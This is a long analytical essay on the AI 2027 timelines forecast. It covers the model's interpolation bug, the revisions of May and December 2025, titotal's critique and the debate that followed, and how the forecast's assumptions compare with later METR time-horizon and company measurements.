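The fix also improves the model's estimates of past time horizons. If past progress is assumed to be slower, fewer 2024-months of progress separate an old model from a new one, and the old model's estimated horizon is too long. With Jurkovic's accelerating trend, the coded formula gives GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, an 80% horizon of about 12 seconds. The intended formula gives about 4 seconds, and the figure from METR's data is 2 seconds. Lifland attributed the improved fit partly to luck, since he hadn't checked it beforehand, and he doubts that a two-second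 horizon means much for a model as weak as GPT-3.

Lifland also tested the corrected formula against estimates of how much each past model had sped up research. He collected estimates from six people, including himself, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, and combined them before looking at the formula's results. The match was imperfect but, in his view, within the uncertainty of the estimates. The formula therefore now agrees with its makers' beliefs about the past. This is weaker evidence about the future, because any curve that keeps the speedup near one until 2025 would pass the same test, even if it then rose much more slowly than the formula's.

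A smaller inconsistency remains after the fix. The model measures distance in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and researchers in 2024 already had some help from AI. Applying the full 1.1 multiplier to that pace counts some of that help twice. The six forecasters estimated that the multiplier was between 1.03 and 1.08 during 2024, so the error is a few percent at the start of a run and matters less as the multiplier grows.

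The intended formula may still overstate the speedup. In the December 2025 model, which calculates AI's help differently, AIs on the way to full coding automation speed up research much less than in the April model. The AI Futures Project attributes only half of that difference to the bug. The other half comes from the shape of the intended curve, which gives a larger speedup in the years before the superhuman coder than the later model does.

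### Why the exponential case bends upward

The trend that Lifland and Jurkovic called exponential has a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The calendar time for a doubling is 4.5 months divided by the total speed of progress relative to 2024, so it shrinks as the multiplier rises.

In Lifland's plain-trend run, the first doubling takes 4.3 calendar months. Halfway through, a doubling takes 2.2 months under the coded formula and 3.1 under the intended one. The last takes about one month under either. On average, each of the 16 doublings takes about 8% less time than the one before, and for Jurkovic's ten doublings the reduction is about 10%. AI help therefore shortens doublings in the plain trend about as much as the superexponential term's 10% does, but the multiplier has a final value and never makes the horizon infinite.

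A run that draws the accelerating trend gets both that acceleration and the speedup from AI's help with research, and titotal described the resulting curve as "doubly squished". Because the speedup also applies to the runs labelled "exponential", titotal objected to that label. A reader who saw a 45% or 50% probability on it, titotal argued, would assume that about half of the forecast came from extending METR's line. Lifland agreed that the wording was unclear, and the table in the write-up now says that the probabilities apply before AI's help with research is included.

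The relabelling matters for anyone who rejects the previous method's arguments for superexponential growth. Setting the probability of superexponential growth to zero doesn't give METR's forecast. A straight line also requires a final multiplier of about one, which means claiming that automating a company's coding would barely speed up its research. Few people would claim that, so some upward bend is reasonable. Its size depends on the final multiplier and on how much of the increase comes before the superhuman coder arrives. The forecasters had almost no data on either in April 2025, when trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up coders were still scarce.

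### Slower growth in compute and research staff

The model also includes factors that slow progress. Training costs have been rising quickly, and Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that companies could keep raising their spending at the same rate without a superhuman coder. If one hasn't arrived by 2029, the rate of compute growth in the simulation halves. The number of human researchers also grows more slowly from about 2028, which the forecasters simplified to a halving of the progress that people contribute.

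The second change is harder to model, because it depends on how human and AI work combine. If AI multiplies what people do, half as much human progress means half as much progress overall, and a multiplier of 3 falls to 1.5. If AI adds to what people do, only the human half-unit disappears, and 3 falls to 2.5. Lifland and Jurkovic took the geometric mean of the two answers:

slowed multiplier = √( (m ÷ 2) × (m − 0.5) )

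The slowdown reduces a multiplier of 3 to 1.9, a loss of 35%. The loss is 48% for a multiplier of 1.1 and 31% for a multiplier of 8.5. The percentage loss shrinks as AI contributes more, but on this formula it never falls below 29%, because under the multiplying view the slowdown always halves the multiplier.

The slowdown has no effect on runs that finish before 2028, so it mostly delays the later part of the forecast. On the plain trend, it also increases the bug's effect. In January 2028, Lifland's plain-trend run has a multiplier of 4.3 with the coded formula and 1.9 with the intended one. The slowdown then delays the coded run by about 3 months and the intended run by about 8, because the intended run has further to go and less AI help to offset the slowdown. With the slowdown included, the bug therefore makes the plain-trend date about 15 months earlier, compared with the 10 months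 in the table.

The halvings are round numbers, and their dates are guesses about when investors and recruiters would reach their limits. The assumption of a slowdown is easier to defend, since spending on training can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. In his May 2025 update, Lifland replaced both halvings with schedules based on separate forecasts of compute and labour.

### Research effort in the May 2025 version

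Another part of that update addressed an assumption the forecasters hadn't noticed making. In the April model, AI that doubles the speed of software progress doubles it permanently. That would be true if each improvement were as easy to find as the last. But researchers generally find the easy improvements first, so the same amount of work should produce less progress over time.

The May version follows the takeoff model of Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development. It combines labour and compute into *research effort*, multiplies that effort by the progress multiplier, and keeps a running total. Each doubling of the total gives the same amount of software progress, so a company has to keep increasing its effort to progress at a steady rate.

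An invented example shows how much this changes. Suppose that without AI the running total of research effort doubles every year, and that AI then permanently doubles the rate at which new effort arrives. After one year the total has tripled instead of doubling, and after three years it is 15 times as large instead of 8 times. That is 1.6 doublings instead of 1 after one year, and 3.9 instead of 3 after three. The lead over the world without AI approaches but never exceeds one doubling, which is one year of ordinary progress. In the April model, the lead would be one year of progress after the first year and three after the third, and it would keep growing.

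By the same reasoning, an AI multiplier that eventually reaches 8.5 can put software at most about three doublings ahead of where it would have been without AI help. The multiplier speeds up progress only while it keeps rising. Of all the May changes, this one moved Lifland's medians the most, by 13 months in the time-horizon method and 8 in benchmarks-and-gaps. The update also raised software's starting share of AI progress from 50% to 55% and treated that share as uncertain, which slightly increases the effect of AI help.

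titotal was unimpressed by the new machinery. Most of its equations and parameters didn't appear in the published explanation, and Lifland hadn't tested it against past data. Those are fair complaints about the update as published. On the substance, diminishing returns are a better-founded assumption than the constant returns they replaced, and leaving them out was also a choice, one that the forecasters had made without realising it. But the old multiplier formula stayed in the code underneath the new equations, so the interpolation bug remained in the May version too, and it went on making AI's help arrive too early until December.

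## What the simulations gave and how far the forecasters relied on them

In April 2025, the two methods gave median arrival dates for a superhuman coder between 2027 and 2032. The code at the time modeled AI's help with research and contained the interpolation bug. Lifland and Jurkovic published the medians beside the forecasters' final, "all-things-considered" estimates. The table gives each median year with its 80% interval.

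| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland and Jurkovic got the same year from time-horizon extension, although Lifland's required horizon was 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. Once the simulation includes AI's help with research, that difference in horizon moves the date by only 11 months on the plain trend and one month on the accelerating one. With the gaps method, the same program gave 2027 for Jurkovic's inputs and 2032 for FutureSearch's. Changing the forecaster could therefore move the date by five years, whereas Lifland's dates from the two methods were 16 months apart.

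The early ends of the intervals are hard to believe. Lifland's time-horizon simulation gave a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by October 2025, six months after publication, although the best public model at publication had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. His gaps simulation gave a 10% chance of a date after 2050, and four days after publication he also changed the top of his final interval from 2050 to "after 2050". That interval includes every year from 2026 to 2050, so the arrival date alone could hardly refute the forecast.

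### Lifland's revision of May 2025

Lifland reran both methods in May with a revised model. The revision was his alone, and his co-authors didn't necessarily endorse it.

| Method | April median and interval | May median and interval | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | 2026, then 2027 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | 2027, then 2027 and 2028 about equally |

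He also measured how far each change moved the median, in months.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | +13 | +8 |
| Chance of superexponential growth rises with the horizon | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's starting share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
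| New schedule for growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
| Both medians, before and after all changes | +18 | +15 |

The separate effects add up to 21 and 13 months, which doesn't match the totals. Lifland warned that random variation between runs could shift each figure by a month or two.

The superexponential term now makes acceleration depend on the time horizon, which affects the two methods differently because they start at different horizons. It delays the forecast from the method that starts at 15 minutes and makes the forecast from the one that starts at a few hours slightly earlier. The new schedules for staff and compute probably left the time-horizon method's median unchanged because a typical run ends before growth slows much.

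Hardly any of the 15-to-18-month change came from new measurements of AI. Lifland had mostly changed his mind about how to build the model, and the biggest revision replaced an assumption the team hadn't known it was making. The April intervals didn't account for that kind of error, because every run used the same equations. A reader in April could have assumed that a different but equally reasonable model might move the forecast by at least a year or two in either direction.

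The story's date remained possible after the revision. In June, Lifland wrote that the new versions still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He added that the chance would stay above 10% for someone who was very confident that growth wasn't inherently superexponential but otherwise agreed with the model.

### Final estimates later than the simulations

For their final estimates, Lifland added two years to the simulated median of the method he preferred, and Jurkovic and FutureSearch each added one. Lifland and Jurkovic explain the adjustment in a single phrase about factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. They don't break it down, and titotal left it out of the critique because there was nothing further to examine.

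The stated reason probably doesn't account for a delay of two or three years. The published forecast already assumes no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains, which covers most of the ways geopolitics could delay a superhuman coder. The remaining possibilities, such as a recession or a collapse in investment, could plausibly add a year.

Lifland's larger shift looks more like a general allowance for things the simulation might have got wrong, whether or not he thought of it that way. His May revision supports this reading, because it moved the median of his preferred method to March 2030, and he had already given 2030 as his final estimate in April. The revision added more than a year to the simulation's median but gave readers who had relied on his final estimate no reason to change their minds.

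Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that the team had put much less work into the first model than into the later one. The first model still affected the team's beliefs. Lifland's timelines lengthened a little after the May revision, and Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, largely because of the timelines model.

Oliver Habryka, who had been involved in producing AI 2027, discussed the timelines forecast in the comments on AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025), a long review of titotal's critique. He compared the forecast's role in AI 2027 to that of a rough estimate in the middle of a blog post, made to check that an idea isn't crazy. He doubted that almost anyone on the project held their beliefs because of the forecast's curve-fitting.

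Kokotajlo thought this understated the model's role but was closer to the truth than saying it played no part. His original median of 2027 was based on arguments about training AIs for long tasks and on a very crude early version of the gaps method. If the finished model had made 2027 look implausible, he said, they would have rewritten the story. It moved his median by a year, so they kept the plot and mentioned the difference in a footnote.

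That account is believable, but many readers had understood the project differently. One participant in the discussion said most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the model hadn't generated the scenario. Lifland estimated that the timelines model got about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team had sent the model's write-up to everyone who received late drafts of the scenario, and he thought almost none of them had looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters did look at it, but the team had mainly asked them for parameter values, and nobody raised the problems that titotal later found.

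### The graph published with the scenario

A side note in AI 2027, headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", graphs METR's time horizons with a curve rising through them into the future. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but as titotal pointed out, the simulation used 10%.

titotal found other problems. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when METR had measured 15. It also left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team explained that their horizons were too short to mean anything, but GPT-3's two seconds are not obviously less meaningful than the eight seconds of GPT-3.5, which stayed in. The two missing points made the curve's fit look worse. When the team restored them in a later version, it also redrew the curve, which the simulation never does in response to data.

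No version of the model had produced the curve. It had no forecaster's name or parameters on it, and one later version of the curve plotted 50% horizons, though the forecast uses only 80% horizons. By titotal's reading of the plot, the horizon took about a year and a half to grow from 8 to 16 seconds and about a year to grow from 16 to 30, so the doubling time fell by much more than the caption's 15%.

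People used the graph to check the forecast. Scott Alexander presented it as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo posted that a newly measured model was consistent with it, though he said it was far too early to tell. But a new model landing on that curve was no evidence for the simulation, because the simulation's predictions were different.

Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. Lifland then plotted the curve against simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. The curve lay at the edge of those runs, and he agreed that it didn't represent them.

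He later explained that the team had made it by extending an accelerating trend, leaving out AI's help with research, and had chosen the 15% so that the curve would reach roughly his required horizon at about the right date. The higher rate was a crude substitute for that help, and a weak one at his central values. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, raising the rate from 10% to 15% saves nine months on the way to his threshold, while AI's help saved about twenty in the April code.

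Lifland had planned to graph a typical run from the real model but ran out of time before the release. He called this his mistake and said the team should at least have labelled the graph clearly. He also thought a correct graph would have shown new models slightly above the predicted trend, which would have been weak evidence for faster progress. Nobody had checked the published graph against the model. The error made the forecast look more accurate than it was, though it didn't hide a failed prediction.

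### Whether the model was worth publishing

titotal's final complaint was about how people used the forecast. Toy models are fine as an intellectual exercise, in titotal's view, but AI 2027 had attached shoddy ones to a gripping story and promoted them on podcasts, and people were making life decisions on the strength of them.

One argument against publishing was that the models had too many parameters for the data. titotal counted nine in the full time-horizon method and about five more added by the gaps method, while METR's trend had 11 data points. Mowshowitz replied that this was less of a problem than it looked because the forecasters hadn't chosen most of the parameters to fit past data.

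He is right that this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. But if the data didn't determine the parameters, the forecasters' judgement did, and other critics worried about that. One commenter argued that if a curve is very sensitive to its parameters, and people pick the values that feel right, they might as well draw it by hand. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his existing beliefs, but probably had to some extent. He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, but not that the evidence was negligible, because the model also rests on METR's time horizons and RE-Bench.

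The presentation was harder to defend. Lifland pointed out that the page showed three sets of forecasts side by side, from which a careful reader could see that the answer depends on who supplies the inputs. In June 2025 he was reluctant to add an explicit warning, because he feared that readers unused to this kind of forecasting would dismiss it as useless. He added one in December. By then the project had already reported nearly a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, and few of them are likely to have returned and seen the warning.

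Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum also argued that a bad formal model can be worse than none. The precision of a formal result can give an argument authority it hasn't earned. One critic gave the example of the economist Paul Samuelson, who predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Another example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it.

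The debt paper also shows why it helps to publish the working, since outsiders could only find the error by examining the spreadsheet. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their work partly by saying they wanted people to see where the dates came from and to be able to criticise or improve on them. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and titotal's backward run eventually led Lifland to the interpolation bug. Nobody could have found these mistakes if the team had only stated that a superhuman coder was likely around 2028.

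Tyler Cowen, an economist who has long said that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review, took the critique as proof that he was right. Mowshowitz replied that the critique was peer review, and that it had worked. But it came late, because titotal had meant to ignore the forecast and wrote the critique, in spare time, only after a video about the forecast reached millions of views. Open criticism can replace review before publication only for work that becomes famous enough to attract a critic, and by then the uncorrected version has spread.

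Most of the corrections since April 2025 have made the forecast later, including allowing for diminishing returns, fixing the bug, redoing the cost-and-speed estimate and lengthening the doubling time. This might be because the team already expected 2027 and was less likely to notice mistakes that made the forecast too early. But the critics were looking for reasons to doubt an early date, so they would have been less likely to find mistakes that made it too late.

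Lifland and Kokotajlo also called the model the least bad one available and challenged others to do better. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody had done better. He accepted that even the least bad model must meet some minimum standard, but he thought this one did. titotal declined to offer an alternative, saying it would also be very shaky.

A simpler alternative was to extend METR's own trend, which by titotal's calculation reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. The trend's single growth rate comes from data, which is not true of any of the AI 2027 curves. But its dates depend just as much on a guess about the required horizon as theirs do, and it leaves out AI's help with research. Habryka pointed out that getting from METR's well-specified tasks to automated research takes many further assumptions, even if the trend line is straight.

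Mowshowitz mainly disagreed with titotal's standard of proof. titotal, a physicist, wanted a strong conceptual justification or a good match with past data before anyone based decisions on a model. Mowshowitz replied that "you don't get to punt the decisions", because people have to choose careers and policies now, and the alternative to a rough forecast is usually an unwritten guess. titotal advised looking for plans that hold up whatever happens with AI and avoiding any that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong.

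Such plans aren't always available. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go straight into government, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade becoming an expert first. A compromise could work badly in both cases. Choosing between these plans requires at least a rough probability that AGI comes early, and titotal didn't give one. But titotal's warning still applies to choices that are hard to reverse, for which a median from a single model is a poor guide.

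Mowshowitz conceded that the model had too little uncertainty in both directions and that the gaps were mostly guesswork. He would have kept something like the simpler time-horizon method, with a wider range for when and how strongly growth accelerates, and used the list of gaps only to inform his intuition. He thought a superhuman coder in 2027 was entirely plausible, but his own median was substantially later.

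Another suggestion from the Effective Altruism Forum was to combine many toy models, including ones in which progress slows or stops, and to give the AI 2027 model only a small weight. This would address the part of titotal's criticism that wider intervals can't fix. In the April simulation, even the slowing trend eventually reaches every threshold, so the simulation gave no probability to progress stopping short of a superhuman coder.

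## How the 2025 assumptions compare with later measurements

Most of the forecast's dates can't be checked yet, but each curve in the time-horizon method also implies a horizon for every month. The table gives the 80% horizons that Lifland's median values produce, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025. The last four rows also account for AI's help with research, using either the formula Lifland intended or the one in the April code.

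| Curve | November 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 33 minutes | 1.0 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 54 minutes | 2.9 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Every 4.5 months, AI help as intended | 56 minutes | 2.6 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Every 4.5 months, AI help as coded | 60 minutes | 3.2 hours | 7.7 hours |
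| Each 10% shorter, AI help as intended | 61 minutes | 4.3 hours | 16 hours |
| Each 10% shorter, AI help as coded | 72 minutes | 10 hours | about 190 hours |

The 80% horizons measured in 2025 fell below every curve. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another user called this strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential line, which showed four hours by the end of the year. That line came from the misdrawn graph, and Lifland's central runs showed only about an hour. But Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November, fell short of that too. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

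Six months later the comparison had reversed. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads its 80% horizon from METR's chart as four hours. This round figure is plausible. The ratio that Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons implies an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 4 hours for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR trusts its tasks to measure.

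Taken at face value, this counts against the seven-month doubling, which gives one hour. It doesn't help much in choosing among the other six curves, because five of them give between 2.2 and 4.3 hours.

METR's next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, with Jurkovic among the contributors. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press account that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the old ratio between 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours. That is near the accelerating curve without AI help and the plain curve with the bug, and well above the plain trend of four hours. However, this evidence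 is second-hand and the conversion is rough.

### What METR changed between the measurements

Going from 27 minutes to four hours takes more than three doublings. Only the fastest curve in the table doubles about that many times in half a year, and the next fastest doubles twice. At least some of the jump comes from METR's switch to a new set of tasks for the second figure.

In January 2026, METR expanded its set of test tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The forecast's starting point barely moved, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon rose by 7%, to an hour. But GPT-5's rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly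 different range of difficulty.

METR also found a mistake in its curve fitting. Its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a March correction to the regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Estimates published before the correction aren't strictly comparable with later ones.

The best models have become harder to measure. A horizon is well defined only if the model fails some of the tasks, and METR described even the larger task set as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month, with an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or nearly 17 months of progress at the forecast's rate. Lee concluded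 that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Human times are least reliable for the long tasks that now matter most. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. If all the human times were off by the same factor, every horizon would shift by that factor and the doubling time would not change. Errors concentrated in the longest tasks are worse for the forecast because they affect only the newest models' horizons, which changes the slope of the trend.

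The measured doubling time also depends on the success rate required. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the 50% horizon on the old set of tasks rose from 56 to 289 minutes, doubling every 3.8 months. The 80% horizon rose from 15 to 27 minutes, doubling every 10.6 months. Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast uses the 80% horizon, while most discussion of METR's trend, and every doubling time METR published in January, uses the 50% horizon.

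### The doubling time

Lifland and Jurkovic's doubling time of 4.5 months, or 137 days, was a fair reading of the pace at the time, though faster than the long-run trend. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) still gave seven months as the main figure, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024. A month later, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought there were reasonably good arguments for much faster progress, such as a 50% horizon of eight hours by that August, but that progress hadn't happened.

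METR's fits of January 2026 depend heavily on where they start:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long fit in the last column uses old measurements for the models before 2023. The forecast's 137 days is close to the new fit since 2023 and about 50% longer than the new fit since 2024. Changing the tasks alone moved the fit since 2023 from 20% slower than the forecasters' assumption to slightly faster. The forecasters' own estimate rose and fell with this fit. It was between 5.5 and 6 months in December 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered it back to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

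The fast rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January release, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been scaling up reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful outcomes, from a small share of their computing, and can't keep raising that share as quickly once it is sizable. METR's researchers warned of a similar one-time boost in 2025. Growth had not slowed by November, for which Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

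A doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.5 months that the forecast started with, but it does not show whether growth is accelerating. If the doubling time had been a steady 3.6 months since March 2025, the 80% horizon would have reached eight hours by September 2026. On the forecast's accelerating curve, where the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 2.7 over the same period, the horizon reaches 7.2 hours. None of METR's measurements could distinguish the two curves. They diverge soon afterwards, and in December 2028 the accelerating curve becomes infinite while the steady one reaches about 1,500 hours.

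### RE-Bench and work inside the companies

The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from the date when RE-Bench saturates, which is harder to check than the time horizon. The best score at the end of 2025 was still below the forecasters' target, and the high pass rates of later models use an easier standard. The time horizon allows an indirect check, because Lifland and Jurkovic both expected an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours at saturation. If Mythos Preview's horizon is three to four hours, models passed that length by the spring of 2026. Jurkovic's median for saturation was about then, and Lifland's was early 2027.

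The remaining gaps depend on how far work inside an AI company differs from a benchmark, and companies have begun to publish figures on that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

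Those four numbers are enough to draw a curve like METR's for each month, if each task is assigned the middle value of its range. The results are rough, because only two points determine each curve and the 80% value lies well outside them. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

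So the 50% horizon on real work has been growing at nearly the rate that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed for benchmark tasks, while the 80% horizon has hardly grown. The curve has flattened, with β falling from 1.0 to about 0.66. Lifland expects a flatter slope if AIs are acquiring general planning skills, but his theory also depends on reliability on short tasks staying well above the success threshold that defines the horizon. In OpenAI's data, the agents seem to succeed on only 80–85% of tasks that take about ten minutes, which keeps the 80% horizon near ten minutes however much they improve on longer tasks.

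Naam gets similar figures for the 80% horizon, nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, and considers them the true measure of how close automation is. The OpenAI figure already accounts for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. Naam estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's scale are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, and that those on the AI 2027 curve are more than 100 times too long.

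The last comparison is with the scenario's fast path, which neither forecaster's median inputs produce without the bug. The other two comparisons weaken Lifland's forecast less than they appear to, because his required horizon already includes a factor of 20 for the difference between METR's hours and real ones. Replacing 20 with 33 adds 0.7 doublings, or about three months on the plain trend, and replacing it with 41 adds about a month more. Jurkovic made no conversion, so the measurements could affect his six-week threshold much more. If his six weeks were weeks of real work, a factor of 33 would add five doublings, or nearly two years.

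The larger problem is the growth rate. If the gap between the two scales keeps widening, as Naam finds it did between June and October, a fixed conversion factor isn't enough. A factor that grew by two doublings a year would offset most of the progress on METR's scale, where a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 2.7 doublings a year. Seven months of data from one company can't establish such a trend, particularly because researchers may give better agents harder work.

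METR's own results point to a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in the November report that require judgement, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This result supports FutureSearch's long estimate for missing feedback more than Lifland's or Jurkovic's, although it can't be converted into a number of months.

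### Grading the pace of AI 2027

The forecasters have also graded the scenario itself. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. It averages these by category so that compute, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, does not dominate. The result is 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which it summarises as 65%. The individual predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

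At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder it places in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive around March 2028. That assumes the later part of the scenario slows by the same factor as the beginning. The project expects compute and research staff to grow more slowly, so it moves its estimate of the period from coding automation to superintelligence by six months to a year.

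Two of the graded predictions are relevant to the timelines model. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical April 2025 run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, and at 0.66 times the pace shown in the misdrawn graph.

The 1.04 is weak support for a date in 2027 because it covers the months when all the curves were close together. The same run requires an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Getting there from the 7 to 10 hours estimated above for September would take three and a half to four doublings in four months, but at 3.6 months per doubling there would be time for only one.

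By August the group put the overall pace at roughly 70–90%. It had dropped the expired mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had been among the slowest, so this estimate is not directly comparable with its earlier, lower one.

AI's speedup of research, the measure closest to the model's progress multiplier, was furthest behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters revised its starting value. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that the scenario came out before METR published its trial of early-2025 coding tools. In that trial, open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The forecasters then lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its start.

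The blog Second Thoughts objected that the speedup is the most important part of the forecast and that its graded pace was only 17%, so the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo replied that the speedup was lower than forecast but had grown at about the expected rate. This could produce such a low grade if progress is measured from the forecast's starting value. For example, if the forecast speedup rose from 10% to 20% and the real one rose from 2% to 12%, both would gain ten points, but the real one would end only two points above the forecast's starting value.

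Lifland gave the same explanation and added that nobody can observe the speedup directly, so the grade compares one educated guess with another. He also said the 17% meant progress was 17% slower than predicted, which is hard to reconcile with the project's scale or Kokotajlo's account.

Their answer is reasonable about the slope, but the lower starting value still matters. Starting Lifland's plain-trend run from a speedup of 3% instead of 10%, with the intended formula, delays the superhuman coder by about five months. The objection to the average is also still valid, because building a data centre on schedule is no evidence of how soon an AI will do an engineer's job. Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies' revenue had risen above the scenario's projection and that revenue depends fairly directly on what AIs can do. That is a better argument for the scenario than for the April model, which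 did not include revenue.

The lag in research speedup may not have lasted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, largely because of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi considers that pace several months ahead of AI 2027.

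## The AI Futures Model of December 2025

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its 2025 methods with a single model that runs from the present to superintelligence. In the model's first stage, AIs take over coding. In the second, they catch up with the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. In the third, they improve themselves without human help. The date of coding automation depends almost entirely on the first stage, with a small contribution from the research taste that AIs gain along the way.

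The new model still starts from METR's trend in time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project, simply extending that trend leaves out three possibilities: compute and research staff may grow more slowly, AI may speed up research, and each doubling of the horizon may get easier. The April 2025 model covered all three, but it estimated AI's effect on research speed by drawing a curve between a guess for the present and a guess for when the superhuman coder exists. The new model calculates that effect from the share of coding that AIs can do.

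### A less demanding milestone

The main milestone is now the *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More exactly, if a company were given the AI today and ran it on 5% of its compute with no human coders, the AI would have to get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI.

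The superhuman coder (SC) amounts to about 27,000 times the labour of the human staff by Lifland and Jurkovic's corrected conversion, while an AC only has to equal the staff. The two milestones are still close in time because the cost of running an AI at a given level falls so quickly. With Lifland's inputs, the new model forecasts the AC in late 2030 and the SC in December 2031. This gap of about a year is also within their corrected estimate of 0.7 to 1.9 years for cost and speed.

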